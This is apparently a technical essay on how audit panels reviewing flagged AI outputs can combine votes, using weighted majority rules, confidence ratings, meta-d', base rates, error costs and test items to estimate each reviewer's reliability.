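The panel adds the weights of the "faulty" votes, subtracts those of the "sound" votes, and finds the output faulty if the total is positive. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush introduced this rule in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). No other way of combining the votes is right more often. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) explains this using the Neyman–Pearson lemma, according to which the best test between two hypotheses compares how probable the data are under each.

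*Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) gives an example with five voters, two of whom are right 90% of the time and three 60% of the time. A simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either strong voter alone. Log-odds weights of 2.20 for each strong voter and 0.41 for each weak one raise the group's accuracy to 92.7%. With these weights, the strong voters decide whenever they agree, and otherwise the majority of the weak voters decides. Any other weights with that effect would do equally well, so small errors in estimating voters' accuracy are often harmless.

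A voter's weight depends only on her own accuracy, but her influence also depends on her colleagues' weights. Shapley and Grofman consider three voters who are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time. Their weights are 0.20, 0.41 and 0.85, so the third voter always decides. If the first voter improves to 65%, her weight rises to 0.62. Any two voters can then outvote the other, so the best rule is a simple majority.

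On a panel of three, accuracy weights change a verdict only if one reviewer's weight exceeds the other two combined. Ada and Ben are right 75% of the time and Carla 73%, so their weights are 1.10, 1.10 and 0.99, and the weighted vote always agrees with the simple majority. If two reviewers are right 75% of the time, the third would have to be right more than 90% of the time to overrule them. In *Individual Confidence-Weighting and Group Decision-Making*, a paper on animal groups, Marshall, Brown and Radford (2017) reason that weighting helps most in small groups whose members are not very accurate and differ widely in accuracy. Audit panels are usually small, but training and selecting reviewers will probably reduce the differences between them.

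### Weights from stated confidence

Even a panel of equally accurate reviewers can gain from weighting if each reviewer's weight varies from vote to vote. The confidence-weighted majority vote does this by replacing p, the reviewer's overall accuracy, with c, the confidence she states in this particular vote. Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2021), in *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*, also give the panel's confidence in its verdict. If S is the weighted total, that confidence is

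1 / (1 + exp(−|S|))

When Ada voted "faulty" with 95% confidence and Ben and Carla voted the other way with 75% and 65% confidence, the total was 2.94 − 1.72 = 1.22, so this rule would give a verdict of "faulty" with 77% confidence.

The rule is optimal if the votes are independent and a reviewer who states 95% confidence is right 95% of the time. Overconfidence does the most damage near the top of the scale, where the log odds rise steeply. Raising stated confidence from 75% to 85% adds 0.64 to a vote's weight, while raising it from 95% to 99% adds 1.65. A vote with 100% confidence has infinite weight, so Meyen and colleagues let it decide the outcome. If two voters are completely certain but disagree, Meyen and colleagues discard both votes and follow the third voter.

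Meta-d' does not show whether a reviewer's confidence percentages match how often the reviewer is right. If Ada wrote 65% and 55% instead of 95% and 85%, her meta-d' would still be 0.85, because the fit depends only on which votes received the higher rating. But the weight of her more confident votes would fall from 2.94 to 0.62.

A reviewer's confidence should match her accuracy at each confidence level, because a match averaged over a whole session can still produce the wrong weights. Suppose she states 90% confidence on half of her votes and 60% on the other half, but is right 75% of the time on each half. Her average confidence matches her accuracy, yet the rule gives her votes weights of 2.20 and 0.41 when all of them should weigh 1.10.

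In *Specialists Outperform Generalists in Ensemble Classification*, Meyen, Göppert and colleagues (2021) work out how much perfectly calibrated confidence could add to a panel. They studied automatic classifiers, but the mathematics applies equally to people. They assume that votes are independent and that the two answers are equally likely to be correct. A "generalist" has the same chance of being right on every case, while a "specialist" is certain on some cases and guesses on the rest. They prove that, for any given level of individual accuracy, a group of specialists is the most accurate and a group of generalists the least.

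With three voters who are each right 70% of the time, the results are:

| Type of voter | Accuracy of the group |
|---|---|
| Generalists, whose confidence never varies | 78% |
| Ideal observers with bell-curve evidence | 82% |
| Specialists, who are either certain or guessing | 89% |

Each specialist is certain on 40% of cases and guesses on 60%. All three guess on 0.6³ = 21.6% of cases, and the group gets half of those wrong, so it is right 89.2% of the time.

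The bell-curve case best matches reviewers as signal detection theory describes them. In that case, replacing useless confidence with ideal confidence raises the accuracy of a panel of three by less than four percentage points, to 82%. Three reviewers with useless confidence could match that if each were right 73% of the time instead of 70%. Adding two more reviewers with 70% accuracy and counting all five votes equally would give about 84%. Weighting is still attractive if confidence ratings take almost no effort to collect, but the potential gain is modest unless reviewers resemble specialists. Some might, if certain faults are obvious to anyone who knows the relevant guideline but invisible to everyone else.

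### The weight of a vote together with its rating

The confidence-weighted majority vote takes each reviewer's numbers at face value. A panel with records of past votes can avoid this by treating the rating as a label and checking how often the reviewer uses it on faulty and on sound outputs. Let r be the vote and k its confidence level (not a position on the evidence scale, as k was in the earlier formulas). The weight is the logarithm of how much more probable that combination is for a faulty output than for a sound one:

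ln [P(r, k | faulty) / P(r, k | sound)]

The probability of a vote and a rating together equals the probability of the vote multiplied by the probability of the rating given that vote. Therefore the weight splits into two terms:

ln [P(r | faulty) / P(r | sound)] + ln [P(k | r, faulty) / P(k | r, sound)]

A positive result is evidence that the output is faulty, and a negative result is evidence that it is sound. Here, the size of a "sound" vote's weight means its value without the minus sign.

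The left-hand term, the vote term, depends only on d' and c. For a "faulty" vote it is the logarithm of the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, or ln[Φ(d'/2 − c) / Φ(−d'/2 − c)]. This term does not assume that a reviewer is equally accurate on both kinds of output. Carla needs strong evidence before she votes "faulty", so that vote has a weight of ln(0.58/0.12) = 1.58, while her "sound" vote has a weight of ln(0.88/0.42) = 0.74. Her overall accuracy gave both votes a weight of 0.99. Ada votes "faulty" on weaker evidence, so her "faulty" vote has a weight of 0.98 and her "sound" vote a weight of 1.25.

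Meta-d' enters through the right-hand term, the confidence term, because the model fitted to estimate meta-d' gives these probabilities. If meta-d' is zero, the fitted curves for faulty and sound outputs coincide. Each rating is then as probable for a faulty output as for a sound one, so the ratio is 1 and the confidence term is ln 1 = 0.

Engineers used the same two-part weight long before anyone defined meta-d'. Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias (1987), in *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems*, studied sensors that could send a central computer only their decisions, perhaps with one extra bit for "confident" or "not confident". They considered four sensors, each with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate:

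| What each sensor sends | Detection rate of the system | False-alarm rate of the system |
|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 99.95% | 1.4% |
| Decision and one confidence bit | 99.98% | 0.13% |
| All its data | 99.98% | 0.1% |

A single bit therefore recovered nearly everything the sensors had lost by not sending their data. These sensors have a d' of 3.29, which is far better than most reviewers, and their confidence makes full use of their evidence. But a coarse rating also helps weaker observers. With three ideal reviewers who each have a d' of 1, a simple majority is right 77.3% of the time. Weighting votes by a high or low confidence rating raises this to 79.8%, and an unlimited confidence scale raises it to 80.7%, so two confidence levels give about three quarters of the possible gain.

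Ada gave the higher of her two confidence ratings to 60% of her correct votes and 40% of her errors, whichever way she voted. The confidence term in her vote weight is therefore ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 for the higher rating and ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41 for the lower one.

| Ada's vote | Vote term | Weight at 95% | Weight at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Faulty" | 0.98 | 1.39 | 0.58 |
| "Sound" | 1.25 | 1.66 | 0.85 |

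The same weights can be calculated directly from her counts. For example, 24 hits and 6 false alarms at the higher rating give ln(24/6) = 1.39, since she saw equal numbers of faulty and sound outputs. A panel with thousands of past votes per reviewer could use this method and would not need meta-d'. Meta-d' is useful when counts are small, because it replaces several unstable ratios with a smooth curve that depends on one number for the reviewer's insight and a few for her confidence thresholds.

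With these weights, the vote on the hospital's disputed treatment claim is nearly tied. Ada voted "faulty" with 95% confidence, and her vote has a weight of 1.39. Ben's "sound" vote has a weight of 1.25, with no confidence term because his rating never varies. Carla's "sound" vote starts at 0.74, but she gave it her lowest rating, which she gives to 18% of her correct votes and 37% of her incorrect ones. If those shares also hold for her "sound" votes alone, the confidence term is −0.73, and her vote has almost no weight. The total is +0.13, which corresponds to a 53% probability that the claim is false. If Ada had given the higher rating to seven of her 15 false alarms instead of six, the total would have been −0.03.

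### How meta-d' changes a verdict

Suppose three reviewers differ only in meta-d'. Each has a d' of 1, a c of 0 and confidence lines at +1 and −1, and each is right 69% of the time. Their "faulty" and "sound" votes have equal weight, and the vote term is ln(0.691/0.309) = 0.81.

If meta-d' is 1, a reviewer gives high confidence to 44.6% of her correct votes and 21.7% of her incorrect ones. The confidence term for a high rating is ln(0.446/0.217) = 0.72. For a low rating it is ln(0.554/0.783) = −0.35. Repeating the calculation for other values of meta-d' gives these weights:

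| meta-d' | High-confidence vote | Low-confidence vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 1.17 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 1.53 | 0.46 |

Suppose one reviewer votes "faulty" with high confidence and the other two vote "sound" with low confidence. If all three have a meta-d' of 1, the weighted votes sum to 1.53 − 0.46 − 0.46 = +0.61, and the panel should find the output faulty. If all three have a meta-d' of 0, the sum is 0.81 − 0.81 − 0.81 = −0.81, and the panel should find the output sound. The verdict changes even though the votes, the confidence ratings and the reviewers' accuracy are the same in both cases.

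In the intermediate case, with a meta-d' of 0.5, the total is −0.10, so the majority wins. This combination of votes and ratings favours a lone dissenter more than any other, so the best weights for these reviewers never overturn a majority. The dissenter wins only when meta-d' reaches about 0.57. Below that, a panel of three equally able reviewers using two confidence levels would gain nothing from measuring meta-d', provided that faulty and sound outputs are equally common and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. A finer confidence scale would allow occasional reversals, because very strong ratings would have more weight.

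With a continuous scale, the relationship between meta-d' and weight becomes exact. Let x be the position on the evidence scale that a rating corresponds to, and let m be meta-d'. For a reviewer with a c of 0, the weight of a "faulty" vote is

A(d') − A(m) + m·x, where A(s) = ln [Φ(s/2) / Φ(−s/2)]

This weight is a linear function of confidence, with slope meta-d' (m). If m equals d', the weight is d'·x, so a vote that is barely more than a guess gets almost no weight. If m is zero, the line is flat and every vote has the weight A(d'), which is 0.81 when d' is 1. Changing c changes the height of the line but not its slope.

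Multiplying each reviewer's vote by her meta-d' or M-ratio, to give people with better insight more influence, is not optimal, though it may seem simpler. A reviewer whose meta-d' is zero would lose her vote, even though her optimal weight is 0.81 if her d' is 1. If everyone on the panel has the same M-ratio, multiplying by it scales all the weights equally and cannot change a verdict, whereas the optimal weights in the example above do change one.

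Multiplication also raises the weight of a low-confidence vote as meta-d' rises, when that weight should fall. In the table it falls from 0.81 to 0.46, because doubt is more informative when it comes from a reviewer who can tell when she is likely to be wrong. Good detection can also matter more than good insight. A reviewer with a d' of 2 and a meta-d' of 0 should have a weight of 1.67 on every vote, more than the 1.53 for a confident vote from a reviewer with a d' and a meta-d' of 1.

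If the M-ratio is above 1, the formula can give a low-confidence vote a negative weight. With a d' of 1 and a meta-d' of 1.5, a "faulty" vote made with very little confidence has a weight of −0.42, so it counts as evidence that the output is sound. A negative weight makes sense if the reviewer noticed contrary evidence only after voting. But since a mixture of easy and hard outputs can also raise the M-ratio above 1, a cautious panel might treat negative weights as zero.

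A vote's weight depends on both the reviewer's meta-d' and the positions of their confidence lines. If the reviewers with a meta-d' of 1 moved their lines from ±1 to ±2, they would report high confidence less often, and the weight of each high-confidence vote would rise from 1.53 to 2.38. Two reviewers with the same meta-d' can therefore mean different things by "95%", so a panel has to interpret each reviewer's ratings separately.

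### Adding the base rate and the cost of mistakes

So far, the panel has found an output faulty whenever the total is above zero. That threshold is right only if faulty and sound outputs are equally common and missing a fault is as bad as raising a false alarm. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, removed both restrictions by adding two constants. For an audit, the total becomes

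sum of the votes' weights + ln(share faulty / share sound) + ln(cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm)

Each cost here is the full difference between judging that kind of output correctly and judging it incorrectly. The two constants sum to −ln β, where β is the likelihood ratio that sets the best threshold for a single reviewer.

In a pool where 20% of flagged outputs are faulty, the base-rate constant is ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the cost constant is ln 10 = +2.30. The verdict on the three reviewers with a d' of 1, one of them confidently voting "faulty" and two hesitantly voting "sound", changes as follows:

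| Pool and costs | All have meta-d' = 1 | All have meta-d' = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% faulty, equal costs | +0.61, faulty | −0.81, sound |
| 20% faulty, equal costs | −0.78, sound | −2.19, sound |
| 20% faulty, a miss costs ten times as much | +1.53, faulty | +0.11, faulty |

The choice of weights matters only in the first row. In the other two, the base rate and costs lead to the same verdict whether or not the reviewers' confidence is informative. A panel that estimates meta-d' but ignores the base rate and costs may lose more accuracy than it gains. The base rate is usually much easier to estimate than anyone's meta-d', because every checked output contributes to it. The cost ratio is harder to estimate, because someone has to judge how much worse a missed fault is than a false alarm.

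The constants can also change how many "faulty" votes the panel needs. If all three reviewers have a weight of 0.81 on every vote, a simple majority is best when half the outputs are faulty and a miss is as bad as a false alarm. If only 20% of outputs are faulty, two "faulty" votes against one give a total of −0.58, so the panel should require a unanimous "faulty". If a miss in this pool is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a single "faulty" vote is enough. Nitzan and Paroush also note that the two constants can cancel, which happens in this pool if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm.

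One of Nitzan and Paroush's corollaries covers cases where the constants outweigh the entire panel. About 5% of all claims in the cardiology study, flagged or not, were false, which gives a base-rate constant of −2.94. Three "faulty" votes with weights of 0.81 add up to only 2.42. If wrongly accepting a claim is as bad as wrongly rejecting one, the panel should therefore accept every unfiltered claim regardless of how these reviewers vote. If the reviewers had a meta-d' of 1, three confident "faulty" votes would add up to 4.59 and could change the verdict. Informative confidence is therefore particularly useful when faults are rare.

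Of the flagged cardiology claims, 47% were false, so the base-rate constant is only −0.13. It happens to cancel the +0.13 from the votes on the disputed treatment claim, which leaves the panel at even odds. The verdict then depends on which error the hospital considers worse. If it thinks leaving a false recommendation in place is even slightly worse than removing a sound one, it should treat the claim as false.

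The base rate causes a further problem for the confidence-weighted majority vote. A well-calibrated reviewer takes the base rate into account when she states her confidence, so adding up three such reviewers' log odds counts it three times. In a pool where 20% of outputs are faulty, the base rate then contributes −4.16 to the total instead of −1.39. The panel can correct this by adding 2.77. The two-term weights avoid the problem because they compare how often a vote and rating occur on faulty outputs with how often they occur on sound ones. As Shapley and Grofman point out, an uneven prior changes the majority required, but not the individual weights.

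Reviewers may also take costs into account by voting "faulty" on weak evidence. The vote term adjusts for this. A reviewer with a d' of 1 and a c of −1 calls most outputs faulty, so her "faulty" vote has a weight of only 0.30, while her "sound" vote has 1.53. The panel can then add the cost constant without counting her caution twice. The adjustment works only if her test items and her real work have similar base rates and costs, since she may move her criterion when either changes.

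### When a less accurate adviser helps more

A less accurate adviser can be more useful than a more accurate one if its confidence is informative enough. ZhaoBin Li and Mark Steyvers studied this possibility in *Beyond Accuracy*, where one person decides whether to follow an AI adviser. Their results therefore apply to panels of human reviewers only by analogy.

In the simplest version of their model, the person is right with probability h on every case and knows this. The AI gives an answer and a confidence score. The person follows the AI if its score implies that it has a better chance of being right than she does, and otherwise keeps her own answer. Let a be the AI's accuracy, and let s be the distance between its average scores on correct and incorrect answers, in standard deviations on a log-odds scale. The person's final accuracy is

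h[aΦ(u) + (1 − a)Φ(u + s)] + a[1 − Φ(u)], where u = [ln(h/(1 − h)) − ln(a/(1 − a))] / s − s/2

The part that begins with h covers the cases where she keeps her own answer, and the last part covers those where she follows the AI and it is right. The AI's type-2 AUC is Φ(s/√2), so the formula shows how much accuracy an adviser can trade for better type-2 sensitivity. A person who is only guessing should always follow the AI, so the AI's type-2 sensitivity makes no difference in that case. Li and Steyvers also find similar trade-offs for people whose own confidence varies.

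To test the model, Li and Steyvers recruited 110 people online and showed them three-second animations of coloured dots. The participants chose which of four colours was most common and rated their confidence. They then saw an AI's answer and confidence and could revise their own. Each person completed 100 trials with one of five simulated AIs and learned the correct answer after every trial. Before receiving advice, participants were right 55% of the time on average.

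| AI's accuracy | AI's type-2 AUC | Final accuracy from the formula, with h = 55% | Participants' final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 76% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 77% | 78% |

With the AI's accuracy fixed at 66%, participants did better as its type-2 AUC rose. The AI with 55% accuracy and an AUC of 0.99 also helped them more than the three more accurate AIs with lower AUCs, and these differences were statistically significant. For the first four AIs, participants' results were close to the formula's predictions but fell increasingly short as the AI's confidence became more informative. This suggests that people did not fully use the best confidence scores. Li and Steyvers describe their model as an upper limit because it assumes a perfectly rational person who knows exactly what each score means.

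The companion paper, *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, examines a case closer to human panels. In its analysis of real image classifications, stronger type-2 sensitivity in either the AI or the human could improve joint decisions.

But few reviewers will resemble the AI with an AUC of 0.99, whose scores almost perfectly separated its right answers from its wrong ones even though it was wrong 45% of the time. Even an ideal reviewer with a d' of 2 and continuous ratings has an AUC of only about 0.80. Participants also received feedback after every trial, which gave them a chance to learn what the AI's scores meant, whereas an audit panel rarely learns the truth so quickly. Advisers that are strong on accuracy but weak on type-2 sensitivity, or the reverse, are also probably uncommon. Across 102 versions of language models on a reading test, Li and Steyvers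 found a correlation of 0.84 between accuracy and type-2 AUC.

For reviewers who fit the bell-curve model, the trade-off favours insight much less. Suppose a panel has three reviewers who are each right 69% of the time and whose confidence is uninformative. Replacing one of them with an equally accurate reviewer who has an M-ratio of 1 and rates her confidence on a continuous scale would raise the panel's accuracy from 77.3% to 77.8%. Replacing one with a reviewer who is right 70% of the time, but whose confidence is uninformative, would raise it by the same amount. Perfect insight adds so little because the reviewer who has it should overrule her two colleagues when they agree with each other on only about 2% of all outputs, and she is wrong in roughly two fifths of those cases.

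## Measuring each reviewer with items whose answer is known

A panel that uses these weights has to estimate each reviewer's d', criterion, meta-d' and confidence lines. It does this with test items, which are outputs of known status mixed into the reviewer's ordinary work.

### What to collect

For each test item, the auditor records its true status, the reviewer's vote and her confidence rating. The fitting software needs only a count of each combination. Fleming gives an example with three confidence levels, shown here as if the task were to review flagged outputs:

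| | "Sound", high | "Sound", medium | "Sound", low | "Faulty", low | "Faulty", medium | "Faulty", high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound items | 100 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Faulty items | 3 | 7 | 8 | 12 | 27 | 89 |

This person judged 332 items and was right on 90% of them. Only 34 votes were wrong, four of them with high confidence. Type-2 measures compare the confidence ratings on correct votes with those on incorrect votes, so their precision depends mostly on the size of the smaller group.

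Crowdsourcing platforms, which pay large numbers of people to label data, have long used test items to check accuracy. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of test items should equal the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. Under this rule, a reviewer who judges 10,000 outputs would see 100 test items. But the rule is for checking label quality, and measuring how well a reviewer's confidence tracks her accuracy takes more data.

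The form on which reviewers answer also matters. In some experiments people give their answer and their confidence in one step, for example on a single scale from "certainly sound" to "certainly faulty", while in others they answer first and then rate their confidence. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, found that two M-ratios from the same person correlated at 0.83 on average in one-step studies and at 0.51 in the others. The studies differed in other ways too, but a one-step scale takes no extra effort to adopt. However, it doesn't record any second thoughts a reviewer has after voting.

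### How 17 measures perform with 50 to 400 trials

*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) is the most thorough test of these measures. It uses six datasets from the Confidence Database, a public collection of experiments with confidence ratings. In all six, people made simple two-choice visual judgments, such as whether a grid contained more X's or more O's.

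Rahnev first made confidence less informative by lowering the rating by one point on a few correct answers and raising it by one point on a few wrong ones. All 17 measures fell, as valid measures should. In one dataset, altering 2% of the trials reduced the average meta-d' from 1.14 to 0.98. But the measures also fluctuate by chance. With 50 trials per estimate, the average drop was only 0.35 standard deviations of that fluctuation, compared with 1.04 with 400.

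He then compared scores on easy and hard versions of the same task, using three datasets with 20, 466 and 484 people. Meta-d' was much higher on the easy versions, with an effect size of 2.47 standard deviations. M-ratio was slightly lower on them (−0.18), so dividing by d' removes most of the influence of difficulty but overcorrects a little. Subtracting d' instead of dividing by it overcorrects more (−0.58).

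For a panel, the most important property of a measure is reliability, or how closely a person's scores agree from one occasion to another. Rahnev measured it by comparing odd-numbered with even-numbered trials (split-half reliability) and by comparing different days (day-to-day reliability). A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that one score can't be used to predict the other.

| Trials per estimate | Split-half, average of 17 measures | Day-to-day, M-ratio |
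|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| 200 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 400 | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The split-half figures come from three datasets with 70, 22 and 20 people. The day-to-day figures come only from the first, in which people did the letter task online, 500 trials a day for six days. Rahnev asks for a replication before anyone relies on them heavily, though he notes that an earlier study of 25 people also found low values.

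The gap between the columns suggests that a person's M-ratio changes from day to day. If chance were the only source of error, multiplying the number of trials by n would turn a reliability of r into nr / (1 + (n − 1)r), by the standard formula for lengthening a test. Going from 50 to 400 trials would then have raised reliability from 0.16 to about 0.60, but it reached only 0.42. Test items therefore give a more reliable estimate when they are spread over several days. By the same formula, averaging four estimates of 100 trials from four different days would give a reliability of 0.54, compared with 0.42 for 400 trials on one day.

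Other properties of a reviewer are much more stable. The day-to-day reliability of d' was 0.84 with 400 trials, and that of average stated confidence was above 0.86 even with 50. An auditor can therefore learn fairly quickly how good a reviewer is at the task and how freely she states high confidence, which is what the vote term and the rescaling of overconfident ratings require. Learning how efficiently she uses her evidence when rating confidence takes far longer. Meta-d' was more reliable from day to day than M-ratio, but Rahnev suspects that this is only because d' is stable.

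He recommends at least 100 trials per person for comparing conditions within the same people, and ideally at least 400 for comparing different people, as a panel does when it gives each reviewer a personal weight. He also advises using a single level of difficulty and a task easy enough that d' exceeds 1.

### A larger and more varied collection

Guggenmos had earlier analysed the whole Confidence Database, which then held data from 145 studies and 6,912 people. Of these people, 1,757 had completed at least 400 trials with a d' above 0.5. Their median M-ratio was about 0.8, but 2.4% had negative values and 4% had values above 1.5. In studies with fewer than 200 trials per person, these shares rose to 4% and 10%.

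His reliability figures are lower than Rahnev's. He split each person's trials into two alternating halves and correlated the M-ratios from the two halves. He calls this test-retest reliability, but both halves come from the same sessions. The correlation was at most 0.6 with fewer than 400 trials in each half, about 0.7 with 400 to 600, and about 0.85 with 600 to 800. Below 400, a person's M-ratio on one half was on average no closer to their own M-ratio on the other half than to the study's average.

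Rahnev attributes the disagreement to many of these studies mixing conditions, whereas he analysed one condition at a time. That is plausible, but his own figures are also puzzling, because doubling the trials from 50 to 100 should have raised a correlation of 0.42 to about 0.60, and he reports 0.86. Flagged outputs mix many conditions, so Guggenmos's figures are probably the better guide for an audit.

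Accuracy matters as much as the number of trials. In Guggenmos's simulations with 400 to 600 trials, M-ratio had a reliability of about 0.8 when people were right 80% of the time and only about 0.4 when they were right 60% of the time. A reviewer who is close to guessing makes plenty of errors, but her d' is so small that dividing by it makes M-ratio unreliable.

### Why audits are harder than laboratory tasks

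Very accurate reviewers cause the opposite problem. One who is right 90% of the time makes only 10 errors in 100 test items. Suppose she gives her higher rating to 60% of her correct votes and to four of her 10 errors. The confidence term for a high rating is then ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. It would rise to 1.10 if she had given the higher rating to two fewer errors, and fall to 0 if she had given it to two more.

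Ada's scores are still very uncertain after 100 items, 25 of which she got wrong. Her type-2 AUC of 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.06, which gives a plausible range of 0.49 to 0.71. Because that range includes 0.5, the value expected by chance, her confidence might carry no information about her accuracy. Her M-ratio of 0.62 has a standard error of about 0.35, even if we treat her d' as exactly known.

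Faulty items may also be scarce. If 20% of the outputs in a pool are faulty and the test items match that rate, 100 test items include only 20 faulty ones. Ada catches 80% of faults, so she would miss four, and those four votes would be the only evidence of how confident she is when she wrongly calls an output sound. The standard error of her d' would be 0.35, up from 0.27 with 50 faulty and 50 sound items. Rahnev excluded anyone who gave the same answer on more than 85% of trials or was right on more than 95%, because their scores can be unstable. Good reviewers of a pool with few faults could easily exceed both limits. These problems would be much smaller with the flagged cardiology claims, 47% of which were false.

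Rahnev advises holding difficulty constant, but an auditor can't do that either. Since mixing easy and hard items inflates M-ratio, every reviewer should judge the same test items or sets matched for difficulty. Two of the 17 measures, meta-noise and meta-uncertainty, come from models that can handle several levels of difficulty at once, but someone has to write a custom model and sort the items into levels first.

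The laboratory datasets also have a known right answer on every trial, whereas experts reviewing AI outputs often disagree about what is faulty. Mistakes in the answer key particularly distort type-2 measures. Suppose a reviewer is right on 90% of items and gives high confidence to 60% of her correct votes and 20% of her errors. Her type-2 AUC is 0.70. If the key is wrong on a random 5% of items, most of those mistakes make a correct vote look like an error, often one made with high confidence. Her apparent errors rise from 10% to 14% of items, a third of them now have high confidence, and her AUC drops to 0.63. The drop is smaller if the key is wrong mainly on hard items, where she is less often confident. Leaving disputed items out of the test set avoids the problem but makes the test easier than the actual review work.

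### Reading a score that is mostly noise

Suppose the reviewers in an organisation have an average M-ratio of 0.8, and one of them scores 1.2 on 100 test items. With a reliability of 0.23, only 23% of the variation in scores reflects lasting differences between people. The best estimate of her lasting M-ratio keeps that share of her distance from the average:

0.8 + 0.23 × (1.2 − 0.8) = 0.89

Statisticians call this shrinkage. If a reviewer's score of 1.2 is one standard deviation above the average, the chance that she is better than average is only about 71%.

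The effect on vote weights is large. The table below gives the weight of a high-confidence vote for two reviewers with a d' of 1, a c of 0 and confidence lines at ±1.

| Measured M-ratio | Weight at face value | M-ratio after shrinkage | Weight after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.67 | 0.89 | 1.45 |
| 0.4 | 1.10 | 0.71 | 1.32 |

A reviewer with the average M-ratio of 0.8 would have a weight of 1.39, so after shrinkage both weights are close to the one the panel would have used without individual testing. Unshrunk scores can also produce wrong verdicts. Suppose three reviewers all score 0.4, and one confidently votes "faulty" while the other two hesitantly vote "sound". With unshrunk scores, the total is −0.24 and the majority wins. With shrunk scores, the total is +0.19 and the dissenter wins, as she would on a panel of average reviewers. Most apparent differences in M-ratio should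 therefore not change the weights.

A hierarchical model such as Fleming's HMeta-d shrinks each reviewer by a different amount. It estimates how much M-ratios vary between people and how uncertain each person's score is, and in simplified form the share it keeps is

(variance between reviewers) / (variance between reviewers + squared standard error of this reviewer's score)

If reviewers' lasting M-ratios have a standard deviation of 0.2, Ada's standard error of 0.35 means the model keeps 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.12), or about 25%, of her distance from the average. Her 0.62 becomes 0.76. With 400 test items, her standard error would halve and the model would keep 57%, giving 0.70. The real model works with logarithms, so its numbers would differ somewhat.

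In Fleming's simulations of groups of 20 people, when each person had fewer than about 200 trials, fitting each person separately often produced false findings about the group's M-ratio. The hierarchical model was reliable down to about 50 trials per person, which is good evidence for using it to estimate group averages. For individuals, Guggenmos found that the hierarchical model had no detectable advantage in real data over simply cutting off M-ratios below 0 and above 1.6.

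The auditor should fit all reviewers in one model, because each estimate depends on the average of the group it was fitted with. The auditor should also collect test items over several sessions and include the variation between sessions in the model. If all the items come from one session, that day's performance will be counted as a lasting trait, and the estimates will shrink too little toward the group average.

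Free software does the calculations. HMeta-d and Maniscalco and Lau's original program run in MATLAB, metadpy offers similar methods in Python, and statConfR provides confidence models and information measures in R. In *METASIGNAL*, Ranjan, Makwana and colleagues (2026) present a Python package that computes all 17 of Rahnev's measures from a plain list of statuses, votes and ratings, and can add uncertainty intervals. They checked it against Rahnev's MATLAB results. The two programs' M-ratios correlated almost perfectly but differed by up to about 0.14 for individual people, because the programs search for the best fit differently. That difference is larger than the 0.09 by which our reviewer with a score of 1.2 exceeds the average after shrinkage.

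### Planted errors in AI reviews

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) used test items on people checking an AI's work. Their system scores teaching videos on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on 10 qualities without help. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, and rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They warned participants that the AI could be wrong, but did not mention the planted errors.

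If a rating of 1 or 2 counts as a catch, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the AI's correct scores. Those rates imply moderate sensitivity (d' = 1.13) and a reluctance to object (c = 0.72). Doctors may do no better. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

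Dong and colleagues also report an AUC of 0.77. This is the chance that a planted error received a lower agreement rating than a correct score, so it measures how well the experts detected errors, not their type-2 sensitivity. To measure type-2 sensitivity, the researchers would have needed to ask the experts how sure they were of their judgments. How strongly an expert disagrees with a score is a poor substitute, because an expert can be certain that a score is only slightly wrong.

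In the study, the experts caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. An auditor who plants blatant errors will therefore overestimate everyone's d'. Flagged outputs that a specialist has already resolved will usually match the real work better. Planting usable errors is also difficult, and the researchers had to discard eight of their 34 on closer inspection, including some on which the experts had no clear consensus.

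The correct scores were uncertain even for the rest. Before the experts saw the AI's scores, their agreement with one another was only 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One researcher decided the correct scores after reading the AI's comments, although the AUC barely changed when Dong and colleagues used the experts' unaided scores as the standard. All 12 experts accepted one video's account of cell division, but the AI correctly pointed out that the video placed DNA replication in the wrong phase, so a majority vote of the experts would have given the wrong answer for that item.

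### When faults are rare

People respond differently depending on how often they meet faults. Making half the test items faulty would give an auditor more faulty items, but the results may not carry over to a real pool with a different share of faults. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* tested the same people with targets on 50% and on 10% of displays. When targets were rarer, their hit rate fell from 58% to 40% and their false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.4%. These averages imply that d' hardly changed (2.3 and 2.4), while c rose from about 0.9 to 1.45.

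Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, found the same pattern across 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rare targets moved the criterion towards "absent" by 1.8 standard deviations but did not reliably change sensitivity. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger effects. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners did not differ reliably from novices.

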